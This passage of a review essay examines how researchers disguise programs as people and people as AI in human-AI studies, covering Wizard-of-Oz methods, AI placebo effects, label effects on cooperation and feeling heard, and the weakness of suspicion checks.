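Readers usually cannot judge how serious these problems are. Of the 54 studies in the review, only two (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors, and only 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Just 24.1% used the method as Kelley had, in repeated rounds of design. Riek responded with guidelines for reporting such experiments. In *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hernández García, Han and colleagues later proposed a standard appendix for details that authors leave out for lack of space.

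The work can also be unpleasant for the wizard. Ethics boards examine the risks to participants but generally do not consider the effect on researchers who must deceive, argue with or antagonise people for hours. Vero's confederates most often described being treated politely (35% of the feedback), but 17.5% of the feedback concerned being ignored and 15% concerned sarcasm, rudeness or other hostility. One confederate reported being insulted several times by people who thought they were insulting a program. The students who played the customer-service chatbot had to deliberately annoy some of the participants, whom they had recruited from their own social circles. Such strain is also a problem for the data if it makes a wizard's replies slower or colder as the day goes on.

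### Output written in advance

Simulated AI avoids many of these problems because no one has to perform. Every participant can see the same output, and the researcher chooses which answers are wrong. Collins reports that the invented food adviser in the 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate impact in 75% of the tasks, so a participant who always trusted it would start from the wrong ingredient in the rest.

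The researchers used these errors to test "cognitive forcing", which means designing the interface to make people think before they accept advice. They found that it can reduce overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI's advice even when it is wrong.

The weakness of simulated AI is that invented errors may not resemble real ones. A real image classifier might fail on dark photographs or unusual dishes, and users could learn to distrust it in those cases. If the invented errors follow no such pattern, participants can't learn when to distrust the AI. Collins adds that participants who doubt the AI exists may treat its advice differently, in which case controlling the errors doesn't let the researcher control how participants interpret them.

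In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock mixed real and simulated AI. They showed 136 people questions about short texts, each with an answer and, for most participants, an explanation. The explanations either highlighted the relevant words in the text or were written sentences. Some came from language models and automated methods and others from earlier participants, but all carried the same AI label. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and asked participants to confirm their consent.

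Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine highlights, but the human highlights did not make them better at judging whether the answers were correct. Across the study, those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to perform worse. Half of the answers were wrong, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer misleads people.

The shared label removed one confound, but the human explanations still came with human answers and the machine explanations with a model's answers, so the wrong answers were not always the same. People's mistakes may be easier to understand than a model's, which could make the human explanations seem more helpful. The result also applies only to human explanations that readers believe came from a machine, since readers who knew the source might have rated them differently.

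### AI that does nothing

In an AI placebo study, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them when nothing is, so any effect must come from the claim and its staging. These studies help in judging the rest of the literature because, if people feel or perform better just from expecting an AI's help, researchers who compare a simulated assistant with no assistant will attribute some of that improvement to the assistant itself.

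von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested this with an ordinary computer mouse. Each of 28 students used it under three descriptions: a plain mouse, a mouse with AI that predicted and corrected their movements, and a mouse with AI that adapted to their heart rate and other bodily signals. For the predictive version, the researchers simulated a connection to a real forecasting model and even staged a small setup error. For the bodily version, participants took off their watches and rested a hand on a sensor that measured nothing, while a screen showed invented readings.

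The task was to click back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, measures the difficulty of each movement in bits:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

A target 2 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken, so someone who reaches that target in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second. This measure combines speed and accuracy once the researchers adjust for where the clicks landed.

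| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with body sensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Participants expected to do much better with the AI, but their performance hardly changed. No one suspected the deception, even when the interviewer asked about it directly, and many described the supposedly predictive mouse as smoother or faster. The differences in workload were not statistically significant. For usability, a standard test found a difference between the three conditions, but a test better suited to the uneven data did not. If usability did drop with the body sensor, the description may not have been the cause, since participants also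 had to keep one hand still.

Demand characteristics may partly explain the rise in expectations. The experimenter read out a technical description of each version and then asked participants how they would perform compared with the other versions, which made the expected answer fairly obvious. The study was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones.

Earlier results are inconsistent. Von Felten and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosch and colleagues in which people who thought an adaptive AI was helping them rated their own performance higher before and after a task, but did no better. In another study, players found a game more immersive after hearing that it used AI. At least one experiment found faster reactions under a sham AI, while others found no change in performance. On this evidence, placebo effects threaten comparisons of what people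 expect or report about an AI more than comparisons of how well they perform. Researchers can guard against placebo effects by giving the comparison group a sham AI rather than no AI.

### Comparing hidden people with working machines

If Wizard-of-Oz studies misrepresent how people respond to AI, their results should differ from those of studies with working machines. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou and colleagues collected 162 studies comparing responses to artificial and human partners, and tested whether the difference in responses depended on how researchers produced the artificial partner.

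The method made a clear difference for one type of response, perceived relational qualities such as rapport, empathy and responsiveness. The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means people rated the artificial partner lower than the human one.

| How researchers produced the artificial partner | Studies | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
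|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | 8 | 0.123 | −0.14 to 0.39 |
| Working machine | 4 | 0.024 | −0.17 to 0.22 |
| Written description (vignette) | 5 | −0.709 | −1.20 to −0.22 |

People who only read about an encounter rated the machine much lower than the human, while people who had an encounter rated the two about equally, whether the machine worked on its own or a person controlled it. Participants in the vignette studies imagined both the machine and the human and interacted with neither, so these studies differed from the others in several ways at once. The result is a good reason to distrust vignettes as a guide to real conversations, but it is much weaker evidence about studies in which a person secretly controls the machine.

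The estimates of 0.123 and 0.024 are encouragingly close, but they do not show that hidden people and working machines produce the same results. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 0.10 between the two methods, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. Using a hidden person could therefore raise the machine's ratings by nearly 0.4 standard deviations or lower them by about 0.2, and twelve studies would be too few to detect the effect.

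To show equivalence, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.2, conventionally a small effect, they would need about twice as many similar studies even if the estimated difference were zero, and more if it stayed at 0.10.

More studies of this kind would still leave the effect of the method uncertain. Zhou and colleagues included only experiments in which the artificial and human partners performed equally well, which excluded cases where the wizard is more capable than any real machine. Researchers had also chosen their methods to suit different tasks and questions, and those differences could hide an effect of the method or be mistaken for one. None of the included studies used generative AI, because the generative AI studies that Zhou and colleagues found did not meet their criteria.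 A more direct test would randomly assign participants to a hidden person or a working system, introduce both as AI and give both the same task.

### Whether language models make fake AI unnecessary

Collins argues that the technical excuse for simulating AI has weakened, because researchers can now use a language model for almost any task. He thinks they could eliminate most of the deception with some thought and work. He concedes that researchers who use a real model lose control over what the AI does. A language model may answer the same question differently for two participants, make no errors in a study about errors, or change when its developer updates it.

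Experiments that use a real model can also deceive participants. Rastogi and colleagues overstated their working model's accuracy as 85% and reversed some of its predictions. Collins points out that the advice participants saw in the main task was right only 58.3% of the time.

Researchers can often keep much of the control without inventing an AI. For the conditions that used machine answers, Pafla and colleagues ran a language model on a large set of questions in advance, found 364 that it had answered completely wrongly, and selected tasks so that half of the answers each participant saw were correct. They truthfully told participants that an AI had produced these answers. The selection made the model look less accurate than it was, which could have misled participants, but the researchers made no claim about its accuracy and could easily have explained the selection.

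Buçinca and colleagues might have done something similar by collecting a real model's mistakes about meals and showing them at a fixed rate. They could then have used only errors that the model actually made, which would make it harder to test a theory about one kind of error but easier to predict how people will use real systems. The same approach could work for the 2026 study of conformity on moral dilemmas, in which a hidden assistant triggered recorded messages. A language model could have written the arguments beforehand, and the researchers could have said so.

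Selecting output in advance does not work for open conversation, where each reply depends on what the participant has just written. A language model can replace the wizard in these conversations and follow the same response rules, which makes the statement "you are talking to an AI" true. Labat and colleagues could now instruct a model to misunderstand customers or reply with irony, although they would have to check how reliably it followed those instructions. Designers still have reason to use a hidden person to test a robot or another device that nobody can yet build. The case for using a hidden person to simulate a text chatbot is now much weaker, and a researcher who does so should be able to name the behaviour that no available model could produce.

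## Programs presented as people

Researchers who compare how people respond to humans and to machines often use a program in both roles. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) pooled 20 virtual-reality experiments, with 911 participants in all, on whether people respond differently to a character when they think a person controls it. Rubo and Neumann count deceptive instructions in 19 of the 20 studies.

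The practice is also common in research on games. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on whether people enjoy competing against a human more than against a computer. In 11 of them, researchers misstated who controlled the opponent. Ten of these used only computer-controlled opponents, so the supposed human was a program. In the other, people controlled the opponents, including the supposed computer.

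The other nine papers told participants the truth, mostly for practical reasons. Four compared opponents who differed in how well the participant knew them or in whether they were in the same room, which is hard to fake. Three needed opponents who behaved realistically, and two described experiments that ran too long to keep up a deception.

Both reviews cover comparisons between human and machine partners, where researchers have an obvious reason to present a program as a person. Researchers who only want to know whether a chatbot helps people write essays have no need to do this, so the reviews' counts do not measure how common deception is in human-AI research as a whole.

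### Pooled effects

In the virtual-reality experiments, participants who thought a person controlled the character reported a stronger sense of being with someone (*g* = 0.65) and rated the character more favourably (*g* = 0.30) than those who thought a program controlled it, but the two groups' behaviour did not differ. The difference in the sense of being with someone was larger in neutral tasks than in unpleasant ones.

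Nearly all of these experiments changed the label by deception, so the pooled figures mainly estimate the effect of the label, and participants' disbelief may have made them smaller. Felnhofer and colleagues took account of how each study made a character seem human-controlled or computer-controlled. But no analysis could have shown whether deception changes the results, because only one study was truthful.

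Ito's pooled effect was also large. Across 25 comparisons from nine papers, people responded more strongly or more positively to a human opponent than to a computer (*g* = 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). Ito attributes the difference to the mere context of playing against a computer. However, 15 of the 25 comparisons come from three papers with truthful labels. The human opponents in those papers were real and may have played differently from the computer, so the pooled figure mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the opponent's behaviour.

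Ito tested whether the result varied with what the researchers measured, how they measured it, whether the same people faced both opponents, and which statistics the papers reported. Ito did not test whether it varied with deception, but the published figures allow a rough check. Eight of the papers measured motivation, such as the wish to play again. Averaging the effects within each paper and then across papers gives 0.64 for the three papers that told participants the truth about their opponents and 0.36 for the five that misstated who or what the opponents were.

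A gap in this direction would appear if participants did not believe the "human" label, or if real people's behaviour makes them more fun to play against than programs. The gap could also be due to chance, since there are only eight papers and two are from the same research group.

### Making the partner believable

Researchers often stage events to support the claim that a program is a person. Rubo and Neumann describe experiments in which participants met a confederate who would supposedly control a virtual character, watched supposedly live footage of that person, or waited for another participant to take over the controls. In some experiments, the experimenter left the room to check on the confederate.

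*Temporal binding is enhanced in social contexts* (Vogel, Jording and colleagues, 2021) combined several such methods. It tested whether temporal binding, the tendency to underestimate the time between one's own action and its result, is stronger when the result is another person's reaction.

Each participant met a confederate of the same gender and a similar age who posed as another volunteer. The two spent several minutes together, then parted after a rigged coin toss that the participant always won. Participants were led to believe that when they pressed a left or right arrow key, their partner, in another room, would look in that direction as quickly as possible. An eye-tracker would supposedly transmit the movement to a simple face on the participant's screen. In fact, the confederate had no further role, and a program moved the face's eyes after 400 or 700 milliseconds. In other rounds,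 participants knew they were giving orders to a computer, and the shapes that made up the face were arranged in an abstract pattern.

Before each round with the "human", the screen showed "Connecting to Partner Computer…" while the experimenter made a scripted phone call to the pretend second room. The program moved the eyes the wrong way in one sixth of the trials, as a person might. To keep the two kinds of round alike, the researchers added the same errors to the computer's rounds and told participants that the statistical analysis required these errors.

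Participants judged the delays to be shorter when they thought a person was reacting. In the first experiment, the story that a person was reacting always came with an image of a face, so either could have been the cause. The second experiment combined each story with each image. The human story shortened the estimates even when the images and delays were the same, so the effect came from the label. A face had a similar effect when participants knew they were dealing with a computer, but combining it with the human story didn't shorten the estimates any further.

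Vogel and colleagues considered whether participants had assumed that people react faster than computers. They thought this probably wasn't the whole explanation, because the face shortened the estimates even without the human story.

The researchers excluded eight of their 64 recruits for not believing the cover story. Every participant had taken part in both conditions, so each exclusion removed the same person from both. This avoids the imbalance caused by dropping doubters from only one group, but the results may still be biased. Someone who noticed no difference between the two partners had more reason to suspect that both were the computer, and excluding such people would make the average effect look larger.

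Researchers can also use real volunteers to make the cover story credible. *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022) describes a brain-imaging study in which participants came to the laboratory in groups of three. The three met briefly and the experimenter photographed them. One then went into a scanner and the others into separate booths. Each participant had to remember where a dot had appeared on a screen and exchange estimates with four partners in turn, supposedly the two other volunteers and two computers. A program simulated all four, and a picture of the supposed partner appeared at the start of every trial.

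Because the partners were simulated, the researchers could decide how far each one moved towards the participant's estimate when revising its own. One "human" and one "computer" moved a long way, while the other two hardly moved. Participants moved further towards the estimate of a "human" who had just moved towards theirs, but did not do this for a "computer". Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in changing one's mind, followed a similar pattern.

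Since the programs behaved the same way under both labels, the label caused the difference in reciprocity. The study does not show how people would respond to a real volunteer, who might give way only sometimes, for reasons a partner could guess.

### Cooperation after meeting a bot

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) asked whether dealing with a bot changes how people later treat one another. In two experiments, 4,171 US adults made 83,411 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

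Participants first played ten rounds with a partner that the researchers described, at random, as a bot or a human. This partner was in every case a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose its moves at random, or played "tit for tat", copying the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten rounds with a new human partner, who really was another participant. The only false statement about identity was therefore the "human" label on the first partner.

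Harrell and Traeger used this deception so that differences in the first partner's play would not affect participants in the next game.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,053 | 2,118 |
| Cooperation with the first partner, "bot" compared with "human" (odds ratio) | 0.35 (0.21 to 0.60) | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.83) |
| Cooperation with the real second partner, after a "bot" compared with after a "human" (odds ratio) | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.64) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.89) |
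| Belief that the second partner was a real person, after a "bot" (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.29 points lower | No significant difference |

The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. Someone who cooperates with a "human" 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.35 lowers those odds to about 0.53, so the same person would cooperate roughly 34% of the time with a "bot" that makes the same moves. With the ratio of 0.52 from Study 2, the figure would be about 44%.

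The label effect depended on how the partner played. Over the ten rounds, participants increasingly took advantage of a "bot" that always cooperated, more than of a "human" with the same strategy. When the partner always defected, the pattern reversed, and by the seventh round of Study 1 participants cooperated more with the "bot" than with the "human". Harrell and Traeger suggest that participants may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may have tolerated behaviour from a bot that they would not accept from a person.

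The first partner's label and strategy both affected how much people cooperated in the next game. People cooperated more with their second partner if the first had played tit for tat than if the first had chosen at random, whether they had thought the first was a bot or a human. A first partner that always defected had the opposite effect, which grew over the later rounds. Separately, people who had thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with the real person they played next.

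At the end, participants rated how strongly they believed each partner had been a real person. In Study 1, those who had started with a "bot" were more doubtful about their second partner, even though that partner was real and they had been told the truth about both partners. This gave Harrell and Traeger an alternative explanation for the lower cooperation in the second game: some participants may have cooperated less because they thought they were playing with another bot.

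The researchers suspected that their pairing method had encouraged the doubt. In Study 1, they had matched each participant with someone from the same condition. Two people who had each just faced a bot that always defected might both start the new game by defecting, and each could then reasonably conclude that the other was another bot.

Study 2 paired participants without regard to condition, and the difference in doubt disappeared. Those who had met a "bot" now rated the second partner as 0.11 points more real than the others did, a difference well within the range of chance. Some extra doubt may have remained among people who had met a bot that always defected, but a statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data no better.

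People who had met a "bot" still cooperated less with the second partner, so doubt about that partner cannot be the whole explanation. The effect was weaker than in Study 1, but Study 2 changed the pairing as well as removing the doubt, and comparing the studies cannot show how much of the weakening came from each change. In Study 1, either both members of a pair had met a "bot" or neither had, so one player's reluctance to cooperate could reinforce the other's. In Study 2, many pairs had only one member who had met a "bot".

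Harrell and Traeger also adjusted for suspicion statistically, and their results held. The adjustment gives them only modest support, because participants reported their suspicion after the games and may have based it on how the other person had played.

Study 2 also tested whether empathy could explain the result. Before playing, participants who expected their first partner to be a bot reported less compassion for it and less effort to see things from its point of view. Adjusting for these answers raised the odds ratio for the second game from 0.74 to 0.82, so reduced empathy may account for part of the effect. But the researchers did not assign empathy at random, and people who feel more of it may be more cooperative anyway.

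The experiments give good evidence that calling a program human rather than a bot changes how much people cooperate with it and with their next partner. They do not show whether playing with a bot lowered cooperation in the second game or ten rounds with a program presented as a person raised it, because no one played the second game without playing the first.

### Closeness in conversation

Holding a conversation requires more of a program than playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it only has to choose between two moves. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports two overlapping studies, with 492 participants in all, in which Kleinert and colleagues used prewritten conversations. Together, the studies separate what participants were told about their partner from who had written the replies.

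Study 1 included 322 people, all of whom were told that their partner was human. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI had written the replies, and whether the conversation was small talk or more personal. Study 2 used only the personal questions and varied both who had written the replies and whether participants were told their partner was a human or an AI. It reused 164 participants from Study 1 and added 170 who were told that their partner was an AI. The table shows average closeness at the end, on the nine-picture scale.

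| What participants heard | Conversation | Students wrote the replies | PaLM 2 wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human" | Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| "Human" | Personal | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| "AI" | Personal | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The difference between the two columns in a row is the behaviour effect, and the difference between the last two rows is the label effect. PaLM 2's advantage under the "human" label appeared only in the personal conversations. In small talk the students did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

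Kleinert and colleagues attribute PaLM 2's advantage to its greater self-disclosure. Software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life gave PaLM 2's personal replies an average score of 38, compared with 32 for the students'. Participants also tended to feel closer to partners whose replies scored higher. Students talking to a stranger may withhold private details, but PaLM 2 had none to withhold because the six people it wrote as were invented.

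Hundreds of people read the replies, but this behaviour effect depends on texts from only six students and six invented characters. The difference might have disappeared if the students had been more talkative. The study shows that these PaLM 2 replies made readers feel closer than these students' replies did, which is a weaker finding than one about AI and humans in general.

The "AI" label may have reduced closeness partly by making the replies look false, even though the words were the same. Readers can assume that a most treasured memory happened if a person describes it, but they know that it is made up if an AI does. The result may not apply to an AI that talked about itself as an AI, because its replies would not look false for this reason.

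Much of the difference in closeness between the labels existed before the personal conversation began. Participants also rated closeness after three introductory exchanges about names, home towns and studies. The published figures imply a gap of about 0.27 points at that stage, compared with 0.45 at the end. During the personal conversation, closeness rose by about 1.0 points under the "AI" label and 1.2 under the "human" label.

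The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This requires PaLM 2's advantage to be larger under the "human" label than under the "AI" label. The averages fit this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant when tested directly (p = 0.155), so the evidence does not support the word "only".

Excluding the six people who doubted the live conversation probably made little difference. Even if all six had been in the personal conversations and given the lowest possible rating, the average under the "human" label would have fallen only from 4.17 to about 4.06.

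A more important limit is that the replies were prewritten. Each partner answered the same questions as the participant but never responded to what the participant wrote. The study therefore measures how people react to a partner's disclosures, but not how well an AI responds to what people disclose to it.

### Messages that make people feel heard

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe an emotionally difficult situation from their own lives, then gave them a reply written by either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers separately varied who participants thought had written the reply, and asked how much it made them feel heard. This needed less staging than a live conversation, because a written message can plausibly come from someone who is no longer there.

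The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did. Yin and colleagues found that the AI was better at offering emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions, which may be less effective at making someone feel heard. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to a news release from USC, where the researchers worked.

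The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants who were correctly told whether the author was an AI or a human felt equally heard by both. Using only truthful labels would have hidden both effects, as with Kleinert and colleagues' averages.

The two studies used different tasks and different language models, which makes it more believable that good AI replies and a dislike of the "AI" label can offset each other. But there is no reason to expect the exact balance to stay the same. A better model would strengthen the effect of the replies, and people who are used to confiding in chatbots might care less about the label.

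Yin and colleagues varied the actual and stated author independently, so they could estimate the behaviour effect, the label effect and any interaction between them. They could not show what happens over a longer exchange, in which each side responds to the other. Comparing people with different beliefs also does not show how someone would feel on discovering weeks later that a comforting message from a "person" had come from a program.

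*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same label effect. Every participant in the experiment received an AI-written reply randomly labeled "human" or "AI". Participants rated replies labeled "human" as more empathetic, but they gave those replies lower ratings the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit the text. Belief about identity may therefore be a matter of degree, since a reader can accept that a person sent a message and still doubt that the person wrote it. Causation could also run the other way, if replies that felt cold made participants suspect AI.

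*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* used the same four combinations of actual and stated author for physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from an online forum. Participants imagined being the patient who had asked the question. This makes it easy to use real medical questions. However, because participants had not written about their own troubles, they could judge whether a reply sounded caring but not whether it made them feel cared for.

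The label does not always matter. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also cites research in which people who disclosed their emotions over a 25-minute conversation benefited emotionally, psychologically and relationally, whether they believed they were talking to a person or to an AI. Putting a difficult experience into words may help regardless of who is listening. If so, a study of that benefit would be less sensitive to the label than one in which people judge the listener.

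### Loneliness and the people who believed

The experiments on closeness and feeling heard used text that could not change with the label. An experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* instead used a live chatbot, which made it harder to keep the partner's behaviour constant and maintain the deception. Participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after.

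| Activity | Participants analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a real person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot was called Jessie and ran on a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. To help Jessie pass as a person, the researchers delayed each reply in proportion to its length and showed a notice that Jessie was writing. If a participant sent two messages within a second, Jessie ignored the earlier one, because a person could not have answered both at once.

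Only 37% of the people in this condition believed that Jessie was human. The researchers had expected some disbelief and planned to analyse only the believers, so they had recruited about twice as many people for this condition as for any other. They dropped the other 63%, which left 32 people.

The experiment was designed to isolate the effect of believing that one's partner is human while holding the technology constant. Excluding participants who doubted that their partner was human undermines this, because it compares a selected group with unselected ones. Before the chats began, the 32 believers were about nine points lonelier than the people who knew they were chatting with an AI. With groups this small, chance could explain the gap, but lonely people may also be more willing to believe they are talking to a person. Since people who start out lonelier have more room to improve, the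 larger drop in loneliness among the believers is poor evidence that belief itself helped.

Assignment to conditions was not fully random either. If someone was due to chat with a real person but the software could not find them a partner within a minute, it moved them to the condition with the disguised chatbot. These people had waited longer than most and had probably arrived when fewer others were online, so moving them changed the make-up of both groups.

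Jessie's behaviour also varied with the label. The researchers described Jessie to the model as an "AI companion" in one condition and a "human companion" in the other, so that it would describe itself consistently. A chatbot instructed to be human can talk about its dog or its weekend, and participants may have enjoyed this whether or not they believed Jessie was human.

The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the label or the effect of belief. Keeping all of the roughly 86 people in the disguised condition would have brought the comparison closer to a label effect, but the reassignment and the different instructions would still have affected it.

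The evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness is better, and it does not depend on the deception. People who knew they were chatting with an AI felt less lonely afterwards, while people who did nothing for 15 minutes felt lonelier. Demand characteristics may have contributed, because participants had first predicted how lonely the activity would make them feel, which revealed the study's purpose. In a week-long experiment, people chatted daily with a companion that they were told was AI. Their average loneliness was 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them, a drop about as large as the one in the first experiment.

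## Whether participants believe what they are told

Only 37% of the people who chatted with Jessie, a chatbot disguised as a human, believed it was human, while other researchers report that nearly all of their participants believed a similar cover story. Some cover stories are more convincing than others, but researchers also ask about belief in different ways, and the method alone can change the measured rate of belief severalfold.

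### Ways of asking

Many suspicion checks start with vague questions and become more specific, so that people with strong doubts can raise them before anyone mentions deception. *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression* describes an interview conducted after an experiment in which a confederate provoked the participants. The interviewer asked what the study was about, what the participant thought of the other participant and the game they had played, and how much they liked the other person. Four raters scored the answers from 0 (not suspicious) to 2 (highly suspicious), and a fifth broke any ties.

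None of these questions is about whether the other participant was genuine. This avoids suggesting the idea, but a participant could answer them all honestly without revealing any doubts. A direct question would reveal more of these doubts, but it would also encourage people who had noticed nothing to look back for something odd.

Other researchers ask participants to rate how real a partner seemed, as Harrell and Traeger did on a seven-point scale. A rating can record mild doubt that would be lost in a yes-or-no answer. But some participants may rate how lifelike the partner was instead of whether they thought it was real, and there is no way to tell what probability a rating of 5 represents. This makes ratings hard to use in the correction that divides a label effect by the share of participants who believed the label.

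A third method is to pay participants for correctly guessing whether their partner was a person or a program. Payment gives them a reason to say what they think, but offering it also suggests that the answer is in doubt. A guess also shows only which answer a participant finds more likely, so someone who sees a 51% chance that the partner was a program should guess "program", even if they treated the partner as a person throughout.

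Researchers can avoid the cut-off by paying for a probability instead. Suppose a participant reports a probability *r* that the partner was a program, and earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if it was and 1 − *r*² if it was not. If their true belief is *q*, they expect to earn

1 − *q*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *q*)*r*²

This is highest when *r* equals *q*, so participants do best by answering honestly. The disadvantage is that they must understand the rule, or at least trust the researchers when they say this.

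The least intrusive method is to read participants' comments for signs of doubt. *Compensate a little, but punish a lot* (Galak and Chow, 2019) used this method in online experiments on how people respond to injustice. Participants were meant to think they were watching one person divide money with another, but both players were programs. A "waiting room" showed the third player arriving after 14 seconds, and later screens displayed a false message about waiting for everyone to click "continue". At the end, participants explained their decisions, said what they thought the study was about and could add comments. The researchers counted how many mentioned suspecting that the other players were not real.

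Looking for doubts in participants' written comments misses everyone who had doubts but did not write them down. Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a doubt. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, three researchers read 2,200 comments on real and fabricated political speeches and marked those that expressed suspicion. Two of the researchers marked 11% of the comments and the third marked 22%. Their agreement was weakest when participants had only read a transcript. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the three pairs of researchers scored below 0.4.

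### What the checks miss

Psychologists have tested suspicion checks by having a confederate pose as an earlier participant and tell some people about the deception. They then see whether those people admit to knowing. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini found in 1998 that only 1 of 81 people admitted that a confederate had told them the answer to a task.

Better questions help researchers detect suspicion. In a later experiment, a confederate warned 69 psychology students that they were about to receive a fake personality profile. The students then read an appeal to help the research by being honest and spent at least five minutes answering questions alone at a computer. Even so, only 36 (52%) showed clear awareness of the deception. Some of the others may not have believed the confederate, but many probably kept quiet, perhaps because they worried about spoiling the study, losing their course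 credit or getting the confederate into trouble.

Rewarding participants for revealing what they know about a study has mixed effects. Students who could earn extra credit for naming the study's true purpose revealed more awareness of it, but they were less likely to admit that someone had told them about the study.

Checks can also create doubts that participants did not have during the experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* reports psychologist David Chester's warning that a question about suspicion may lead people to reconstruct the study "through a suspicious lens". The experiment in which researchers admitted the deception before asking about it found no increase in reported doubts from the admission, but it did not test the effect of the question itself. Researchers can estimate how many doubts a question creates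 by asking it of participants who were told the truth about their partner.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, no one has systematically validated suspicion checks, and many researchers do not report using one. Barrett, Neuberg and Luce reviewed 1,130 studies that a leading social psychology journal published between 2000 and 2022. About three quarters involved deception, and only 13% of those reported a suspicion check. In a survey in 2000, 52% of social psychologists who used deception said they used such checks, so either they exaggerated or many checks go unreported. In *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* (2023), the three psychologists call for better-tested tools and changes to journals' policies.

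Chester goes further and argues that researchers should stop using the checks to exclude people until someone has shown that the checks work. He adds that excluding doubters may disproportionately exclude members of groups that scientists have exploited, who have good reason to be suspicious.

### Comparing the reported rates

The share of participants who report doubts depends on the true share of doubters (*s*), the proportion of doubters whom the check catches (*h*) and the proportion of believers who report a doubt anyway (*f*):

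reported share = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

In one of Galak and Chow's experiments, 12 of 198 participants (6.1%) expressed doubts in their comments. Assuming no believer reported a false doubt, the true share of doubters was about 12% if half of them mentioned their doubts, and 61% if only a tenth did. The comments alone therefore cannot support Galak and Chow's conclusion that they convinced participants the other players were human. Their results are better supported, because they hardly changed when the participants who had mentioned doubts were left out. However, this is reassuring only if the silent doubters resembled the ones who spoke up.

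Other published rates of belief vary widely. *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* reports that everyone in its experiment believed that two algorithms were participants in neighbouring rooms. In *Depression-related difficulties disengaging from negative faces are associated with sustained attention*, more than a third of participants doubted that anyone was watching their speech online.

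| Study | What participants might have doubted | How researchers looked for doubt | Share who doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic modulation of social influence* | That two partners were people | Indirect questions | None |
| Galak and Chow | That two other players were people | Free comments | 3.5% to 6.1% in three experiments |
| *Who are you?* | That every player was a person | A direct question | 30% (6 of 20) |
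| *Depression-related difficulties* | That evaluators were watching online | Reports of suspicion | 35.9% (14 of 39) |

The share of participants who report suspicion can depend on what they are asked about, even within the same group. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser asked 927 online workers about their suspicions after a coin-tossing task (*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, 2022). Some kind of deception was suspected by 17%, but only 4% suspected that the stated purpose was false.

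Galak and Chow's 6.1% is the share of participants who volunteered a doubt about players who were in fact fake. In a 2026 experiment by Ferraz and Houf, which used paid guesses, a majority thought they were more likely dealing with a program than a person, even though the "human" label they had been shown was true. People may well have become more suspicious since chatbots became common, but the difference between these results is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend, because the studies measured doubt in different ways and about different things.

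The same group of people could produce both figures. Imagine 100 participants who have played a game with an unseen partner.

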